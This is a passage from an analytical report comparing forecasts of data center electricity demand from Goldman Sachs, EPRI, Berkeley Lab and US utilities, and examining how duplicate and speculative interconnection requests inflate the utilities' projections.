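The analysts based their forecast on how much computing data centers do and how much electricity each unit of computing uses. They attributed flat power demand from 2015 to 2019 to the move to the cloud and to efficiency gains of about 15% a year in large cloud data centers. By 2020, more than 90% of the work had moved to the cloud, so little of that saving was left. The analysts calculated that efficiency gains in cloud data centers then fell to 1% or 2% a year, so power demand would grow almost as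 fast as computing.

The analysts inferred the slowdown in efficiency gains from an increase in data centers' worldwide electricity use, from about 240 TWh in 2020 to 350 TWh in 2022. The first figure was their own estimate from several sources and the second came from the IEA, so the change of source could explain some of the increase and some of the apparent slowdown.

Davenport and colleagues expected AI to add about 200 of the 650 TWh and to account for about 20% of data center electricity in 2030, whereas AI servers use 55% of the US total in Berkeley Lab's Reference Case.

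The analysts expected data centers to grow from about 3% of U.S. electricity demand to 8% in 2030. If total demand grows 2.4% a year, as they assumed, 8% would be roughly 380 TWh. That is close to EPRI's highest case from May 2024, which used the same 15% growth rate, and far below Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh.

Davenport and colleagues thought growth in power demand would depend on what limited companies' server purchases. If companies needed only a fixed amount of computing, more efficient chips would let them buy fewer servers, and power demand would grow least. If nothing limited purchases, companies would buy just as many of the newer, more power-hungry servers, and demand would grow most. In the base case, budgets limited purchases, and demand growth fell between the two.

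Those budgets have since grown. Goldman Sachs' *AI to drive 165% increase in data center power demand by 2030* (2025) raised the forecast only slightly, to 165%, and in December Goldman Sachs (2025) raised it to 175%. The forecast then rose to 220% in Goldman Sachs' *How Rising Hyperscaler Reinvestment Impacts the 6 Ps Driving Power Growth/Constraints* (2026), which examined how much more the largest cloud companies were reinvesting. If the 2023 base has not changed, 220% growth means about 1,300 TWh in 2030, slightly above the IEA's highest case and well above its central projection of 950 TWh.

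The February 2025 article also estimated that the world would have 122 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2030. This global figure is not directly comparable with the 132 GW at the top of Berkeley Lab's 2024 range, which is for US grid connections. Berkeley Lab's figure for average draw is a better comparison. Its Reference Case has US data centers drawing an average of 74 GW in 2030, about 60% of the capacity Goldman then expected worldwide.

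### Goldman's US forecast for 2027

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), by the bank's commodities analysts, relies on a list of projects, as EPRI's 2026 study does. The American Public Power Association, a utility trade group, reported the figures behind it. The analysts project about 95 GW of capacity at the end of 2027 and assume 70% utilization, which gives 66 GW of demand. Developers added 8.5 GW of capacity in 2025 and are scheduled to add 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027.

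Goldman's 66 GW is the level at the end of 2027, so the average for the year would be lower. If capacity grows evenly through each year, data centers draw about 54 GW on average in 2027 and use about 470 TWh, compared with about 375 TWh in Berkeley Lab's Reference Case. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 250 TWh from Goldman's figures and 234 TWh from Berkeley Lab's, so the forecasts are fairly close in 2025 and diverge mainly in 2027.

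Goldman's analysts expect only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time. If the schedule does not already allow for these delays, and late projects from 2026 do not open in 2027 either, the forecast for 2027 consumption falls to between 375 and 395 TWh, which nearly closes the gap with Berkeley Lab. The completion rate therefore accounts for most of the disagreement, and for most of the width of EPRI's range.

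### McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group

Consulting firms' estimates varied widely. In 2023, Boston Consulting Group expected data centers to triple their share of US electricity, from 2.5% to 7.5% in 2030. Its starting share was well below the 4.4% that Berkeley Lab later estimated for 2023. A McKinsey estimate that predated EPRI's first study had the same growth rate as EPRI's 10%, which led to 296 TWh in 2030. Shehabi and colleagues describe a 2024 McKinsey projection as closely aligned with their Reference Case, at more than twice that level.

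### Are these forecasts too opaque to trust?

In their 2024 report, Shehabi and colleagues criticized both kinds of forecast. They called many of the models behind financial firms' projections "proprietary or methodologically opaque", citing Goldman Sachs as an example. They wrote that other forecasts were often extrapolated from utilities' load forecasts, citing EPRI's May 2024 paper. They thought investors and the public needed more rigorous models, but they did not want readers to dismiss the existing projections.

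The criticism of EPRI is only partly right. Its first study was an extrapolation, but the growth rates came from Statista, McKinsey and commissioned experts. EPRI also noted that its state projections did not reflect the growth in utilities' recent plans. In October 2024 it said that it had not used applications to utilities, because duplicate requests inflate them. EPRI showed its arithmetic, so anyone can reproduce the four totals, although the experts' reasons for choosing 5% or 15% are harder to check.

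The criticism of Goldman is fairer. Davenport and colleagues explained their main assumptions and gave a range, but the public version of their report is redacted, and some of the yearly efficiency figures are estimated or inferred. The announcement of the 220% forecast lists six factors but gives no numbers for them. Berkeley Lab also relies on proprietary data, however. Goldman has a commercial interest in the subject, which it discloses, and the April 2024 report highlighted 16 stocks that its analysts recommended buying.

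EPRI's first range was inaccurate despite the forecast's openness. Its four growth rates give between 158 and 175 TWh for 2024. EPRI's later estimate for that year is 177–192 TWh, including mining, and Berkeley Lab's is 192 TWh without it. By Berkeley Lab's estimate, consumption exceeded EPRI's highest projection in the first year. The main problem was the base, which was about 16 TWh too low according to Berkeley Lab's revised figures. Those figures show growth of 14% in 2024, just inside EPRI's range of growth rates.

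Shehabi and colleagues were worried about forecasts that exaggerated demand, but the two they singled out, from EPRI and Goldman Sachs, were lower than their own. EPRI's low scenario for 2030 is now almost as high as its highest scenario was in May 2024, and Goldman Sachs has raised its worldwide forecast three times.

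## Utility and grid-operator forecasts, and speculative requests for power

Utilities have evidence that Berkeley Lab, EPRI and Goldman Sachs lack, because developers send them interconnection requests, which are applications for a grid connection of a stated size. The utility must then judge how much of the requested power it will ever need to supply. Grid operators, which run the high-voltage network for many utilities, face the same problem on a larger scale.

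Developers' requests for power far exceed any forecast of data center use. They have asked for nearly 400 GW, more than half of the country's summer peak demand, according to illuminem's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article. In Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, data centers need only 148 GW of grid connections in 2030, including those they already have.

### From a request to a forecast

Utilities forecast demand from homes and small businesses statistically, using weather, population and past sales. That method does not work for a few very large new projects. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consulting firm Grid Strategies, lists what a utility has to estimate for such projects: how many will open, when they will connect, how fast their demand will grow, how high it will peak, and how their average demand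 will compare with that peak.

Suppose a utility has received ten requests for 500 MW each, or 5,000 MW in total. It expects 40% of the projects to open by 2030, each site to peak at 70% of its requested power once full, and demand to have reached three-quarters of that level by 2030. It would add 5,000 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 1,050 MW, to its 2030 forecast. If it instead expected 60% of the projects to open and each site to peak at 90% of its requested power, the same requests would add 2,025 MW. These percentages are illustrative. Utilities often set the real ones by professional judgment, and the industry has no standard practice for vetting projects.

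Georgia Power uses a model of this kind, which starts with announced projects and allows for the chance that a developer will choose another utility, abandon the project or use less power than expected. Shehabi and colleagues report that Microsoft still objected, saying Georgia Power was overestimating demand from projects whose developers had not yet chosen it as their supplier. Microsoft was not a neutral critic, because it also wanted the model to give more value to renewable energy, but as a large data center operator it knows how companies choose sites.

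### One project in four queues

One reason developers file several requests is that no public guide shows where a connection would be cheap or quick. They have to ask utilities, and each utility needs time to study the request. Arne Olson of the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) gave this explanation in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's 2026 podcast *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth*. He said a developer might have ten requests with different utilities for every one or two data centers it intended to build. The data center company Flexential often negotiates with several power providers at once to see which request will succeed first, according to Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue*.

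If a developer plans one 500 MW data center and requests the full amount from each of four utilities, their queues will include 2,000 MW for that one project. Suppose the developer builds it, and its demand peaks at 350 MW (70% of the requested power) and averages 280 MW (80% of that peak). It would use about 2.5 TWh a year. An analyst who treated all 2,000 MW as constant demand would expect 17.5 TWh, about seven times as much.

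Utilities usually can't detect duplicate requests. PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, said developers often keep their other requests secret for competitive reasons (Levy, 2025, *The AI bubble may be showing up in an unexpected place*, Associated Press). Jonathan Koomey, Shehabi's longtime co-author, said in Canary Media's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand* that national or regional tracking could help, but no public version exists.

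Other requests come from developers who have no customers or financing. Igal Feibush, who runs a data center development company in Pennsylvania, told Levy that the vast majority of projects would drop out because many of their backers were new to the business. Shana Ramirez, also of E3, described the same influx of newcomers in the podcast.

Removing duplicates would still leave a lot of demand. The National Academies' *Context on Data Center Energy Use and Impacts* (2025) summarizes EPRI's summer 2024 survey of 25 utilities, 48% of which had received a request for at least 1,000 MW at a single site. Of the 22 utilities that answered a question comparing requests with current peak demand, five had requests that exceeded their peak, and one utility had requests for 2.5 times its peak. Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026) reports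 that the energy economist Severin Borenstein also described routine duplicate filing in August 2026, but it adds that the remaining demand may still exceed what the grid can handle.

### What the utility forecasts add up to

Wilson and colleagues at Grid Strategies combined the forecasts that utilities and grid operators submit to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, along with one more recent update. These planners expected summer peak demand to grow by 166 GW from 2025 to 2030. Three years earlier, they had expected five-year growth of 24 GW.

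| Planning area | 2030 peak, as forecast in 2022 | 2030 peak, as forecast in 2025 | Growth from 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | 85 GW | 139 GW | 53 GW (62%) |
| PJM | 154 GW | 184 GW | 30 GW (19%) |
| Georgia Power | 16 GW | 26 GW | 8 GW (45%) |
| All US planning areas | 846 GW | 980 GW | 166 GW (20%) |

Data centers account for about 90 GW of the 166 GW. Market analysts expected data centers to need little more than 65 GW of additional power by 2030, so Grid Strategies concluded that the utilities' forecasts were probably about 25 GW too high.

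Comparing these figures with Berkeley Lab's requires the load factor, the ratio of average draw to peak draw. Berkeley Lab's calculations use capacity utilization, which is lower because it divides average draw by the size of the connection. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, reported a load factor of 82% for large data centers in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80%. At 80%, another 90 GW of peak demand would use about 630 TWh a year. Adding Berkeley Lab's 234 TWh for 2025 gives about 865 TWh in 2030, slightly above the top of Berkeley Lab's range, 843 TWh. The analysts' 65 GW would give about 690 TWh, fairly close to the Reference Case of 649 TWh.

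The utilities' forecasts are therefore high but not absurd. They would require roughly the outcome that Berkeley Lab considers an unlikely combination of extremes.

The estimate of a 25 GW excess is rough. One benchmark is a May 2024 projection by the investment bank TD Cowen, based on chip shipments, and technology companies have greatly increased their spending since then. Another is a database with about 60 GW of scheduled projects, which may be incomplete. If these benchmarks are too low, the utilities have overestimated by less than 25 GW.

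The US Energy Information Administration's forecast of total electricity use is another reason to doubt the utilities' forecasts. The utilities expected use to grow 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030, but the agency expects growth of only 2% in both 2026 and 2027, according to *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026). If the agency is right, use would have to grow about 8% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the utilities' total. That is faster than the 7.4% average of the 1960s, when air conditioning was spreading.

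### Texas and PJM

Texas accounts for almost a third of the forecast national growth in peak demand. In 2024 its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), told lawmakers that peak demand could nearly double by 2030. The 2025 forecast in the table is lower but still implies 62% growth in five years.

About 18 GW of the 53 GW comes from general industry, hydrogen production, and oil and gas, leaving about 35 GW for data centers and everything else. S&P Global (2026) puts data center demand in the ERCOT region at about 2.2 GW in 2025 and expects it to nearly double in 2026. It could reach 8 GW by 2030, about 6 GW more than in 2025. Some of the difference between 35 GW and 6 GW may be cryptocurrency mining or electric heating and vehicles. But if most of the 35 GW is data centers, Texas alone could account for all 25 GW that Grid Strategies considers excessive.

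ERCOT's energy forecast also looks too high. It adds 498 TWh, but 53 GW of new peak demand would use only about 466 TWh even if it ran at full power every hour of the year. Growth outside peak hours can explain such a gap, as electric heating does in New York. But Grid Strategies suspects that some planners also assume large customers will run at close to 100% of their peak all year, which it calls unrealistic.

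Texas has since passed a law to improve the information ERCOT receives. Developers must disclose whether they have requested power elsewhere in the state, though this rule would not reveal duplicate requests in other states. The law also requires regulators to set standards for proving a substantial financial commitment to a site.

In autumn 2025, PJM was considering changes that could add as much as 27 GW to its 2030 forecast. On January 14, 2026, it lowered its outlook for demand growth. The reduction came too late to affect prices in an auction held just before, in which PJM bought commitments from power plants to be available in future years. Expectations of booming demand had pushed those prices to a record.

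Even if the total is lower, the growth will be concentrated in a few places. In its 2026 forecast, PJM expects the largest increase in summer peak demand through 2030 in Dominion's part of Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, according to Certrec's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers*.

### When a request costs money

Ohio offers the clearest test of how many requests for power are serious. In July 2025, state regulators approved a special tariff for data centers served by AEP Ohio, with credit or collateral requirements and a minimum bill for new loads above 25 MW. A customer pays for up to 85% of the capacity it contracts for, even if it uses less. A customer that reserves 500 MW and draws 300 MW could therefore have to pay for 425 MW. The tariff discourages duplicate and oversized requests.

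AEP Ohio's data center requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after the change, which required developers to accept financial risk. Some of the other 17 GW may have been real projects that moved to utilities with easier terms, rather than speculative requests. The remaining 13 GW may not all be built, but it is better evidence of future construction than the original 30 GW was.

Larger financial commitments discourage speculative requests more. Dominion proposed collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, with some exemptions. At that rate, a 500 MW project would require $750 million, so a developer would probably not file four requests.

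### Berkeley Lab's position and the utilities' record

In their 2024 report, Shehabi and colleagues wrote that their method of counting equipment avoids the overestimation that can result from tracking projects that have "not yet selected a power provider". A server can run in only one place, so a national count includes it once, however many requests for power its owner has filed. The method can still overestimate demand if companies buy fewer chips than analysts expect or cannot connect them to power.

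The report also said that utilities' past forecasts "consistently overestimate both peak and average demand", citing another Berkeley Lab study, Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues' *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018). The study compared forecasts in the long-term plans of 12 western US utilities from the early and mid-2000s with what happened. Most of the utilities had overestimated growth in both energy use and peak demand.

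*Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (2016), the longer version of the study by Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, found that by 2014 energy use had grown more slowly than expected at 11 of the 12 utilities. They had forecast growth of between 0.6% and 2.6% a year, while actual growth averaged close to zero. Portland General Electric had the largest cumulative error, at 19% of the electricity its customers used over the period. Eight of the 11 forecasts that included peak demand overestimated its growth.

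The utilities' forecasts were too high because the 2008 recession cut demand and the utilities kept expecting a quick recovery. They lowered their forecasts in later plans, but not by enough. Duplicate requests did not cause these errors, and the study covers one region and one severe recession, so it is weak evidence about the size of the error in today's forecasts.

Utilities with more industrial customers generally made larger forecasting errors. Some utilities reported that industrial companies announce plans to arrive or expand but rarely give notice that they will shrink or close. Data center developers have the same incentive to tell a utility about growth but not about cancellations.

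More recently, however, utilities seem to have underestimated the start of the current boom. In 2022, planners expected summer peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025. In the 2025 forecasts, they raised that figure to 25 GW, which is still a forecast rather than measured demand.

### Shehabi's own remarks

Shehabi wrote the 2024 report, including its criticism of utility forecasts, with nine other people. His own comments at a National Academies workshop on November 12, 2024, were more tentative. He said that data center growth could flatten again or continue as AI improved and shortages of chips and energy eased. He called the lack of transparency about data centers' energy use and growth one of the biggest challenges for modelers.

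Shehabi also asked EPRI's Thomas Wilson whether data centers were using the new capacity that utilities were bringing online or buying it for later. Wilson said this was unclear, but he thought they were probably using it as soon as they could because customers were waiting for GPU time. He said that might change as capacity grew. Unused capacity at real data centers is a separate problem from requests for data centers that nobody will build.

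### The utilities' reply

Utilities have to start building before they are certain of demand, because power plants and transmission lines take longer to build than data centers. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). Ramirez said a data center can be built in less than a year.

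Utilities have also traditionally considered a shortage worse than a surplus. Customers pay for idle equipment until demand catches up if utilities build too early, but utilities may have to impose rolling blackouts if they build too little. Olson said this gives them good reason to forecast somewhat high. But he added that data centers weaken the argument, because the sums at stake are so much larger and the demand may never catch up.

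The utilities also filter requests before including them in their forecasts. The 90 GW of data center growth they forecast is less than a quarter of the nearly 400 GW that developers have requested, although some of those requests are probably for years after 2030. PPL Electric Utilities, in Pennsylvania, expects data centers to more than triple its peak demand by 2030. It told Levy that the projects it counts have contracts with financial commitments, often of tens of millions of dollars. Vincent Sorgi, head of its parent company, told analysts in November 2025 that the "near-term risk of overbuilding generation simply does not exist".

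That goes too far, because a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, though much stronger evidence than an application, is small beside the collateral that Dominion proposed. PPL also has a financial interest in high forecasts, since regulated utilities earn a return on what they build. London Economics (2025), a consulting firm, found that uncertainties in data center forecasts tended to bias them upward, and warned that other customers would probably pay if a utility built for demand that did not appear.

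Opponents of new power plants can also overstate their case. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Experts say utilities’ projected data center growth is speculative* (2026) gives roughly a 0.2% chance to the growth that utilities in Georgia and three neighboring states are planning for. The center is an advocacy group that disputes the need for new gas plants in the region, and such a precise probability depends on a model of a market where forecasts have been both too high and too low.

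### Why a national count cannot tell one utility what to build

Even if Berkeley Lab's model predicted national consumption perfectly, individual utilities still wouldn't know how much of that demand to expect. In the earlier example, a 500 MW project has requests at four utilities. If each utility gives it a 25% chance and plans for 125 MW, the four forecasts add up to the correct total of 500 MW. But the utility that gets the data center will be 375 MW short, and the other three will each have planned for 125 MW that never arrives.

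In an ordinary forecast, individual errors largely cancel. Olson described a medium-sized utility with a million customers and a peak of 5,000 MW, for which no single household's decision matters. But a 250 MW data center adds either its full load or nothing, depending on whether it opens. If the utility has ten such proposals, each with an independent 50% chance of opening, the expected load is 1,250 MW. The actual load will fall between 750 and 1,750 MW about nine times in ten, a range of 1,000 MW, or a fifth of the utility's current peak.

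With a thousand such proposals across the country, the total would usually be within about 6% of the average. The national forecast is therefore easier in this respect, though a slump in AI spending would cancel many projects at once and make both forecasts wrong.

If utilities' forecasts nationwide together require more servers than manufacturers can supply, some of the forecasts must be wrong. Utilities need information about individual projects to find out which. Ramirez recommended that utilities count a project only once the developer has put down money or signed a service agreement. Shehabi and colleagues suggested that researchers study "demand bidding", in which large customers would bid for the power they expect to need and join a queue for it, much as power plants already compete to supply it.
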